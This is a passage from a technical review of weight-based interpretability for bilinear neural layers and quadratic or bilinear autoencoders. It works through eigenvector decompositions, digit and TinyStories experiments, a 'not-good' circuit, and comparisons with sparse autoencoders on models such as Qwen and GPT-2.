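As with the SVD, we can approximate $Q$ by keeping only the $k$ eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value. The error in the output is at most $|\lambda_{k+1}|\,\lVert x \rVert^2$ for every input $x$, where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue we dropped, again in absolute value. A description fitted to recorded activations has no comparable guarantee. But a large eigenvalue doesn't mean that its eigenvector matters in practice, because real inputs may rarely point in that direction.

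### The product of two inputs

Take a layer with a single hidden unit that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. Its interaction matrix, before and after symmetrisation, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric matrix has the eigenvalue $+\tfrac12$ along $(1, 1)$ and $-\tfrac12$ along $(1, -1)$. After scaling both eigenvectors to length one, the formula gives

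$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{4}.$$

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For bits, this is a logical AND. Neither eigenvector computes the AND alone. The positive term also responds when only one input is on, and the negative term cancels that response. The last row shows that, because of the squaring, the layer cannot distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

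Any single hidden unit gives a similar pair. If it multiplies $a \cdot x$ by $b \cdot x$, its two eigenvalues are

$$\tfrac12\big(a \cdot b \pm \lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert\big),$$

so one is positive and the other negative unless $a$ and $b$ are parallel.

The interaction matrix removes much of the layer's gauge freedom. A different layer could compute $x_1 x_2$ by squaring $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ in one hidden unit and $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ in another, then subtracting the second square from the first. Its weights would be quite different, but its interaction matrix would be the same.

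The eigenvectors still depend on how the layer's inputs are scaled. Suppose the previous layer doubled $x_1$ and this layer halved the matching weight to compensate. The network would compute the same function, but the eigenvectors would correspond to $2x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$. Training sets these scales, and they need not be meaningful.

### Biases and unknown output directions

Many layers add a constant, or bias, to each linear map. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this gives a bilinear layer linear and constant terms as well as pairwise ones:

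$$(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx + (c \odot Wx + b \odot Vx) + b \odot c.$$

The same analysis works if we append a 1 to the input and treat the biases as an extra column of weights. For example, the logical OR of two bits is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. With the extended input $(x_1, x_2, 1)$, its interaction matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

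The last row and column hold the linear terms. Without biases, a layer could still compute OR on bits as $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_1 x_2$, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this did not harm performance.

The method also needs an output direction. When there is no obvious choice, they use a simple form of the higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey had suggested. They flatten the two input indices of $B$ into one, which gives an ordinary matrix, and take its SVD:

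$$B_{kij} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u^{(r)}_k\, q^{(r)}_{ij}.$$

Each $u^{(r)}$ is an output direction, and each $q^{(r)}$ is an interaction matrix with its own eigenvectors. In a digit classifier, the direction with the largest singular value separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The next direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Many of the directions with smaller singular values were harder to describe, and overall the results were no easier to interpret than those of a digit-by-digit analysis.

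### Digits and clothes

For their main image experiments, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear map to ten class scores. The final map supplied an output direction for each class. They then used the embedding weights to display each eigenvector as an image.

Most of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were close to zero. The leading positive eigenvectors resembled either the whole digit or a stroke typical of it. For the digit 5, the first two responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the lower part. Negative eigenvectors tended to pick out evidence against a digit. For the digit 4, one highlighted a region that would turn the 4 into a 9 if filled in. On clothing, the leading eigenvectors responded to edges, such as the gap between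 trouser legs.

The eigenvectors can also help explain individual predictions. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors reduced the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5. A 2 with a straight slanted stroke matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2, and the network classified it as a 7.

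These patterns were consistent across training runs. When Pearce and colleagues trained networks of the same size five times, the leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was higher for larger networks. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), also compared networks of different sizes. The best matches between a network with 30 dimensions and one with 300 had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although some of the matched pairs still looked alike.

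A few eigenvectors were enough for accurate classification. In the workshop paper, keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. In the later experiments, keeping only a handful per digit reduced it by about 0.01%. So on this task, the readable part of the layer accounts for nearly all of its accuracy, which pictures of the eigenvectors alone would not have shown.

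### Finding overfitting and building attacks

Without regularisation (training techniques that discourage overfitting), the eigenvectors were much less tidy. Many had large values at isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues took these as signs of overfitting and found that adding random noise to the training images removed them. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off units, had little effect, even at high rates. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors but did little to make each one clearer.

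In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise throughout the network raised accuracy slightly, from 98.05% to 98.34%. But the clear pictures come from networks trained partly to be readable, and the method produces messier pictures of networks trained without these measures.

To test whether the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions, Pearce and colleagues used them to construct adversarial masks, patterns that push the network towards a wrong answer when added to an image. They computed the masks from the weights, without running the network or training anything. An eigenvector for the digit 3 would not work well as a mask by itself, because it overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits and would activate several of those too.

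Instead, they took ten leading eigenvectors and used a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inversion, to find a mask that activates one of them but not the others. For two overlapping directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the mask for the first is $(1, -\tfrac43)$, whose dot product is 1 with the first and 0 with the second. A mask for the digit 3 need not look like a 3, because it must also cancel any overlap with the other eigenvectors.

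The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, even for a network trained with noise. In many of the errors, the network predicted the intended digit. For a network trained without regularisation, a mask limited to edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. This confirms that the odd patterns at the edges were a real weakness, not an artefact of the decomposition.

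### Recovering a known rule

A stronger test is to start with a network whose task is known and check whether that task can be worked out from the weights. Stephen Casper published such a challenge in 2023. A network labelled MNIST images as true or false, and participants had to find the rule. The rule was that an image counted as true if it closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge by combining several methods, using the original dataset and a hint.

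The eigenvector method cannot analyse Casper's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They used the difference between the scores for true and false as the output direction. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the hidden 1, with the digit in one colour and its surroundings in the other. That eigenvector alone was enough for the task. The other eigenvectors mostly sharpened the boundary to fit the training images, and they disappeared with more regularisation.

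The method can recover an algorithm from weights alone, but only after retraining with a suitable architecture, so the result is not direct evidence of what Casper's network had learned. The rule also suits a bilinear layer unusually well, and most others would not fit into one eigenvector so neatly. An image and its negative give opposite values when compared with a centred copy of the target, and squaring makes the two values equal. A single squared term can therefore express nearly the whole rule, though the network needed biases for the threshold.

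### Words in a one-layer transformer

Image classifiers are an easy case because a reader can view any input direction as an image and recognise what it shows. Language models are harder because a reader can't tell what a direction inside one represents from its numbers alone.

A one-layer model avoids this problem because its feed-forward layer acts directly on the scores for the next word. *Weight-based Decomposition* uses such a model, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. To study the word "swim", Pearce, Dooms and Rigg took its output direction and subtracted the average direction for other common verbs. Without the subtraction, the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb.

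They then looked for the texts that activated each eigenvector most. One positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals. A negative one responded to water where nobody swims, such as rain, puddles and baths. The leading positive eigenvector was less clear because it responded both to phrases like "love to", which can precede "swim", and to people putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". Interpreting the eigenvectors required text, even though the weights determined them.

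Some interactions can be read from the weights without running the model on any text. Attention brings information from an earlier word to the current position, and the bilinear layer multiplies it by information about the current word. The weights fix the effect of each product on the score of each possible next word. For predictions of a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one attention head paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. The model had learned that speech follows "she said," and similar phrases.

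### A circuit for "not good"

In a deeper model, a middle layer feeds other layers, so the words' output directions are no longer a reliable guide to what its output means. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers in a 6-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters. The autoencoders' features gave them directions with rough meanings. They then rewrote the bilinear tensor in terms of these features, so that each entry measures how strongly two input features together drive an output feature.

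The main example is a feature in layer 4 called "not-good". It is active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. A second feature, "not-bad", points in almost exactly the opposite direction and makes words such as "bad" and "sad" more likely.

The strongest interactions for "not-good" form an AND. Features that predict negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but features within each group don't interact much with each other. If the story so far seems to lead to "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good".

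Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. The $x_1 x_2$ example has the same pattern, where a feature that is active alone produces two terms that cancel. Because a difference of two squares factors into a product, the two leading terms together equal one weighted sum of the inputs multiplied by another. The eigenvalues imply that the directions of these two weighted sums are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.03. The circuit is therefore close to a single multiplication of negation by expected sentiment.

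Using only these two eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in the feature's strength, so the two eigenvectors leave out much of the computation. They also state that they picked this circuit by hand. The example shows that a readable circuit can exist in the weights, but not how common they are.

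### How many features are this simple?

Pearce and colleagues tested output features more broadly in the TinyStories model and in two larger models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

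This is better evidence than one chosen circuit, but the correlations exclude inputs on which the feature is inactive, and they are generally lower on those inputs. This omission matters because a description of a feature should also explain why it stays inactive. The interaction matrices come from the weights, but the output directions come from SAEs, so the result also depends on recorded activations.

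They showed how much it depends on them by training five SAEs for different lengths of time on the same layer of the largest model.

| Relative training time of the SAE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The mean correlation more than tripled, even though the language model's weights were identical in all five cases and the SAEs were almost equally good by the usual measure of reconstruction error. One interpretation is that longer training brings the SAE's features closer to directions that the layer uses. Pearce and colleagues describe the change as a hidden transition near convergence. Someone who had stopped training early would have concluded that most of this layer's features were not simple.

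They conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable even for large language models. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model whose features they analysed had 335 million parameters.

### Eigenvectors and concepts

An exact decomposition can still divide a computation into parts that don't match its natural concepts. In the AND example, the natural concepts are $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the eigenvectors are their sum and difference. The "not-good" circuit has the same problem, since a reader has to combine its two leading eigenvectors to recover negation and sentiment.

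Overlapping concepts cause trouble for a different reason. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, and concepts need not be. Suppose a layer detects two similar features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and adds their squares:

$$(d_1 \cdot x)^2 + (d_2 \cdot x)^2 = x^{\top} \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} x.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors along $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The first eigenvector is a blend of the two features and the second is a contrast between them, so neither matches an original feature direction. The large gap between the eigenvalues would also suggest that one feature matters far more than the other, although the layer weights them equally.

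A single eigenvector can also contain more than one concept, because it responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, one eigenvector for the digit 1 had a 1 slanting one way in its positive part and a 1 slanting the other way in its negative part. The three images that most strongly activated another eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. That eigenvector made sense only together with a negative eigenvector that responded to the horizontal bar of a 4 and probably cancelled the effect.

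Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors may mix concepts. They propose applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself, which would allow directions that are not perpendicular. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), a later paper on autoencoders with quadratic features, reports that repeated training runs recover the same input subspaces but different individual components within them. A group of directions may therefore be a better unit of analysis than a single vector.

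### Replications and extensions

Two other groups have since built on this work on images and arithmetic. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, wanted a layer that learns faster than a bilinear one, so they passed $Vx$ through a function that shrinks large values. They repeated the procedure on both image datasets, and the leading eigenvectors again resembled digits and clothes. Their similarity to an ordinary bilinear layer's eigenvectors was about 0.95 for the most important ones and never below 0.5.

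This independently supports the finding that the patterns are stable. However, the modified layer is no longer quadratic. Its shrinking function returns about 1 for an input of 2, and the eigenvectors do not account for this shrinkage. They still show well what the layer responds to, but they do not describe its output exactly.

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, asked whether separate parts of an interaction matrix remain separate during training. If $Q^\star$ is the matrix to be learned, they write it as a sum of independent components and follow gradient descent on the squared distance between $Q$ and $Q^\star$. The strength $c_i$ of each component then changes according to

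$$\dot{c}_i = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is its target strength, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent it. No other component appears in the equation, so in principle one could remove a component by setting its target to zero and leave the rest intact. In experiments on small algebraic tasks, such as addition modulo 97, they found that multiplicative networks recovered the structure of the task and allowed more selective unlearning than ReLU networks.

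The derivation assumes that $Q$ already lines up with the components of $Q^\star$, so part of the separation is built into the starting point. It also measures error on the matrix itself, whereas real training measures error on data, and correlations between inputs can mix the components again. The equation gives reason to expect cleaner editing in bilinear layers under favourable conditions. The experiments give this some support, but only on tasks with known algebraic structure.

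*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extends the original work, which Alice Rigg co-authored, to convolutions. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg trained a bilinear agent to find cheese in a maze and report that keeping two eigenvectors for each output channel of the convolutional layers restored full performance. This result was guaranteed, because each channel multiplies just two weighted sums. Its interaction matrix therefore has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both eigenvectors keeps the entire layer.

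A more informative experiment used the agent's final layers, where many hidden units contribute to each action and the interaction matrix has many relevant eigenvalues. The agent still solved nearly every maze with only the largest eigenvalue kept for each action. But Oozeer and colleagues found the eigenvectors difficult to interpret without data, and even the inputs that activated them most were usually uninformative.

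In networks with several bilinear layers, the interactions multiply from layer to layer. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) develops a decomposition for these networks.

### Applying the method to existing models

Most language models in use have gated layers that pass one side of the product through a nonlinear function. Tarasov and colleagues regard this as the main practical obstacle, since it means that a model with bilinear layers has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried a cheaper route. The gate in many models is

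$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z),$$

usually with $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes linear and the layer becomes bilinear.

They took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ gradually to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with its gate unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. So a bilinear model may not need to be trained from scratch. Bilinear layers also perform nearly as well as standard gated ones in small language models. But the conversion changes weights throughout the model, so an analysis of the converted model describes the original only to the extent that the two compute their outputs in the same way. The experiment did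 not test whether they do.

The alternative is to approximate an existing network without changing it. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for the quadratic function that best matches a given feed-forward network when its inputs follow a normal distribution. The quadratic function has interaction matrices, so the same eigenvector analysis applies. For an ordinary ReLU network trained on MNIST, they had to refine the quadratic fit numerically because the full calculation required too much computation. The fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, and the leading eigenvector for the digit 3 looked like a 3.

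They also tested the simpler linear fit on the network itself by removing the fit's four most important directions from the test images. This reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, although people could still read the digits. The fit therefore captures directions that the original network uses. But it is close only on average, and only for inputs like those assumed in the fitting, so it doesn't provide the guarantee for every input that a bilinear layer does.

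## What do quadratic features find inside ordinary language models?

Polynomials can also describe the activations that pass between a standard model's layers, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation vector $x$ linearly, with one direction $w_i$ for each feature:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a model's concepts correspond to such directions.

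Some concepts don't fit along one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a circle and places temperatures and ages along smooth curves. When they moved activations gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's next-word probabilities also changed gradually.

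### A circle as one feature

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with Wednesday at $(1, 0)$. An SAE feature that points at Wednesday computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. A quadratic feature is a symmetric matrix $W$, and its strength is $x^{\top} W x$. The simplest quadratic feature aimed at Wednesday computes $x_1^2$ and has rank 1. Adding $x_2^2$ raises the rank to 2.

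| Day | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | $x_1^2$ | $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Monday, Friday | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Saturday, Sunday | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

The SAE feature responds to three days. An SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs at least three directions to rebuild the whole circle, and none of them represents "day of the week" by itself. The rank-1 quadratic feature responds to both Wednesday and the weekend, because squaring removes the sign. The rank-2 feature responds equally to every day and gives 0 for an activation with no component in the circle's plane. Its eigenvectors span that plane, so projecting an activation onto them shows which day it is.

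Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually represent curves in a fragmented way. Some features cover a short stretch, others contribute along much of the curve, and many are redundant. After training an SAE, one can look for groups of related features by checking which ones tend to be active together. A bilinear autoencoder is meant to learn these groups during training.

### Rebuilding products of activations

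Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with quadratic features, and developed it further with two colleagues in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. It rebuilds the matrix $xx^{\top}$, which contains every product of two entries of $x$, instead of $x$ itself:

$$z_i = x^{\top} W_i\, x, \qquad xx^{\top} \approx \sum_i z_i W_i.$$

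The quadratic representation hypothesis is the assumption that a few features are enough for this. The later paper adopts it as a working assumption, much as SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis.

For an activation with 1,024 entries, $xx^{\top}$ has about a million, and a set of 8,192 features would need 8.6 billion numbers if every matrix were written out. The kernel trick avoids this. Expanding the squared error gives

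$$\Big\lVert \sum_i z_i W_i - xx^{\top} \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j K_{ij} - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \lVert x \rVert^4,$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $W_i$ and $W_j$. If $W_i = w_i w_i^{\top}$, then $K_{ij}$ is just $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, so training never has to build a $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix. $K$ itself has 67 million entries, but it is the same for every input, and the program can compute it in blocks. The computation grows with the square of the number of features. Even so, each autoencoder took only about 15 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

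A penalty encourages each feature to be strong on a few inputs and weak on the rest. It depends only on relative strengths, so training can't reduce it by shrinking them all by the same factor. However, nothing sets the small strengths to exactly zero. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the strongest features for each token, they needed more than 500 to get competitive reconstructions, whereas an SAE typically keeps a few dozen.

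The autoencoder has three versions. In the atomic version, each feature is ideally a single square, $W_i = w_i w_i^{\top}$. In practice, it multiplies two weighted sums that may differ, so it can have rank 2. In the composite version, each feature is a weighted sum of a few atoms from a shared set of 16,384. Only 0.1% of the possible weights are nonzero, an average of about 16 atoms per feature. In the unrestricted version, each feature can be any weighted sum of the atoms.

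The later paper also proves that atomic features are more selective than linear ones, by a factor of about $10^{56}$ in 1,024 dimensions, but this factor comes from using the same threshold for a projection and for its square. The square exceeds 0.5 only when the projection exceeds 0.71 in absolute value, while the linear feature only needs a projection above 0.5. With equivalent thresholds, the atomic feature would respond to twice as many random inputs as the linear one, because it responds to both positive and negative projections.

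### Shapes in Qwen 3.5

The main experiments used Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), a small open language model. At every layer tested, the unrestricted version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. Results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were similar, although errors on Llama were much higher because its activation vectors are twice as long.

This order is unsurprising, since each version has more freedom than the one before. There is also a simple reason for the atomic version to struggle. If a model just adds two concept directions, so that $x = a d_1 + b d_2$, then

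$$xx^{\top} = a^2 d_1 d_1^{\top} + b^2 d_2 d_2^{\top} + ab\,(d_1 d_2^{\top} + d_2 d_1^{\top}).$$

The squares of the two separate directions cannot produce the last term. Composite features may therefore score better simply because concepts occur together, even if the model represents nothing along a curve.

The bilinear autoencoders also had lower error on $xx^{\top}$ than an ordinary SAE in most layers. But the SAE had been trained to reconstruct $x$ and could use only 32 features at a time, so this is weak evidence that quadratic features are better.

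At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite features well. Many composite features had one main direction, but others had several. Features trained on the same activations without the limit on mixing were consistently high-rank, so the low dimension depends on that limit.

Dooms, Gauderis and their colleagues describe four patterns that they found by plotting activations along each feature's leading eigenvectors:

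| Pattern | What the plot shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | Points along a line or cone | Specific years |
| Cluster | Separate groups in a shared space | References to the USA, with a group for each token in "U.S." |
| Interpolation | One concept spread between others | "Drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol |
| Subset | Similar words with opposite feature strengths | "In" before a time and before a place |

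They chose these examples by hand, so the table doesn't show how common each pattern is. In the 2025 paper, about half of roughly 50 candidates showed some nonlinear structure. The plots also over-represent strong activations, and Dooms and Gauderis warn that leaving out weak ones can create gaps between groups that don't exist in the full data. One randomly chosen feature combined words such as "world" and "global" with "believe" and "think", probably because the two groups happened to share a subspace.

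### Different features, the same subspace

Two autoencoders can use different features and still rebuild every input identically. Suppose $W_1$ and $W_2$ are perpendicular matrices of length one, and we replace them with

$$\frac{W_1 + W_2}{\sqrt2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{W_1 - W_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Every reconstruction stays the same, but each new feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either old one. This is another case of gauge freedom. Both pairs have the same reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty and the limits on each matrix.

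*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* measures both kinds of agreement from the autoencoders' weights. For individual features, it finds the best one-to-one matching. For the whole, let $M$ be the linear map that takes $xx^{\top}$ to its reconstruction. The similarity of two such maps is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(M^{\top} M')}{\lVert M \rVert^2 + \lVert M' \rVert^2},$$

which equals 1 when the maps are identical. (The paper prints $K$ in place of $M$, but $K$ depends on the arbitrary order of the features. The 2025 paper uses $M$.)

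When autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, their individual features agreed by just 15–50%, but the subspaces those features spanned agreed by more than 90% if the penalties were similar. Between different versions of the autoencoder, individual features agreed even less, but overall similarity remained high.

Such high overall agreement would be very unlikely by chance. Symmetric matrices of this size form a space of 524,800 dimensions, and 8,192 features can span at most 1.6% of those dimensions, so two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 1.6%.

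The 2025 experiments, on Qwen 3 (0.6B), also varied the random seed. Autoencoders trained with different seeds had an overall similarity above 99%, but similarity was considerably lower between the densest and sparsest autoencoders. Individual features scored 0.5 to 0.6 across sparsity settings. They are more stable than they appear from those scores, because an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 on this measure.

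Ordinary SAEs show a similar pattern. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in another run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, about 75% of the time. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions and often responded to fragments of words. They spanned similar subspaces in different runs, but those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so they constrain the features' directions much less than a single plane would.

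Bhalla and colleagues offer an explanation for unstable features. If a concept lies along a curve, many sets of directions can cover it equally well, and each training run may produce a different set. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, three overlapping arcs could cover them, starting from any point.

### What the squares leave out

Because $(-x)(-x)^{\top} = xx^{\top}$, a bilinear autoencoder cannot distinguish an activation from its opposite. This is useful if a model represents one concept in both directions along a line, but it loses information if the two directions represent different concepts, such as Wednesday and the weekend.

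The loss may be smaller in practice. If all activations share a large constant component, a quadratic feature can multiply $x_1$ by that component and recover the sign of $x_1$, just as appending a 1 to the input lets a bilinear layer represent linear terms. The shared component would also prevent any two activations from being exact opposites.

More seriously, nobody has yet tested whether the model uses the shapes these features describe. Dooms, Gauderis and their colleagues leave such causal tests to future work. Bhalla and colleagues showed in a steering experiment that some curved arrangements affect a model's output, but they found those curves using labelled examples rather than a bilinear autoencoder.

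### Interactions between SAE features

One can instead keep an SAE's linear features and let them interact, because features don't always combine by simple addition. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. The changes in the active features did not match how people would judge the change in meaning. If features just added up, a yellow shovel would keep all the features of a shovel and gain some for yellow.

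PolySAE, which Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) present in *PolySAE*, keeps the usual encoder, so each feature still responds to a direction. The decoder adds quadratic and cubic terms:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{r} \Big(\sum_i U_{ir} z_i\Big)^2 c_r + \lambda_3 \sum_{r} \Big(\sum_i U_{ir} z_i\Big)^3 e_r.$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds by itself. The vectors $c_r$ and $e_r$ are further output directions, and $U$ determines how much each feature contributes to them. Expanding the square shows that features $i$ and $j$ together add

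$$2\lambda_2\, z_i z_j \sum_r U_{ir} U_{jr}\, c_r,$$

which can point in a new direction. At the word "Starbucks", for instance, features for "star" and "coffee" are both active, and their product can add something that neither adds alone.

For GPT-2 Small, storing a separate vector for every ordered pair of 16,384 features would take about 206 billion numbers. PolySAE instead uses 64 quadratic and 64 cubic terms, much like a CP decomposition. It has about 3% more parameters than an ordinary SAE and took 20% longer to train.

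Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a classifier could sort texts by topic, language or sentiment using only the most relevant feature. The scores below are F1 percentages, averaged over six datasets and three kinds of SAE. The last column gives the gains they report when the classifier uses five features.

| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Advantage, one feature | Advantage, five features |
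|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The average advantage with one feature is about 8 points, but it is smallest on Gemma, the largest model, where it almost disappears with five features. So the ordinary SAEs for Gemma contained much the same information, spread over more features.

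The evidence that the interactions capture meaning is mixed. Their strengths hardly correlate with how often two features occur together ($r = 0.06$), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features correlates strongly with it ($r = 0.82$). Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that PolySAE learns more than word statistics. But covariance is calculated from how features occur together, and random interaction weights would also give a correlation near zero.

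GPT-4o-mini also rated 70,000 pairs whose interactions passed a strength threshold, and 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. Without ratings for weakly interacting pairs, it is hard to know how much of this is due to the interactions.

They also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27. However, the steering vector was the sum of the two linear directions, $a_i + a_j$, without the interaction term. The experiment therefore suggests that training with interactions improves the linear features, but it doesn't test the interactions themselves.

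### From activations to weights

These results are reasonable evidence that groups of directions, and sometimes products of features, are useful units for describing activations, but weaker evidence that activations are fundamentally nonlinear. PolySAE could reproduce any ordinary SAE by setting its interaction terms to zero, yet its reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven of twelve comparisons and lower in only three.

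Neither method explains how the language model computes its activations. The geometry of a quadratic feature comes from the weights of the autoencoder, which was trained on recorded activations. Two language models with different weights could produce the same activations on that data, and both would then yield the same features.

A quadratic feature also doesn't imply that the model multiplied anything. In the example where $x = a d_1 + b d_2$, the model only added two directions, and the product $ab$ appeared because the autoencoder had to rebuild $xx^{\top}$. Similarly, PolySAE's product of "star" and "coffee" could describe an activation that the model looked up as a single memorised name.

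Finding out would require tracing the features back through the model's own layers. Pearce and colleagues could do this for SAE features on either side of a bilinear layer, but the Qwen 3 models have ordinary gated layers, so no fixed table of pairwise effects connects the quadratic features before a layer to those after it.

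## Can weight analysis span several layers and compare whole networks?

Unlike a gated layer, a bilinear layer has a fixed table of pairwise effects. Contraction joins the tables of successive layers into one tensor that describes the whole network for every input. This tensor is far too large to write out, but researchers have still used it to rank the directions inside a network by their effect on the output and to measure how similar two networks are.

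### Stacked layers form a tree

Take two bilinear layers without biases, with bilinear tensors $B^{(1)}$ and $B^{(2)}$. The first layer's outputs are $h_p = \sum_{i,j} B^{(1)}_{pij}\, x_i x_j$. The second layer multiplies these in pairs:

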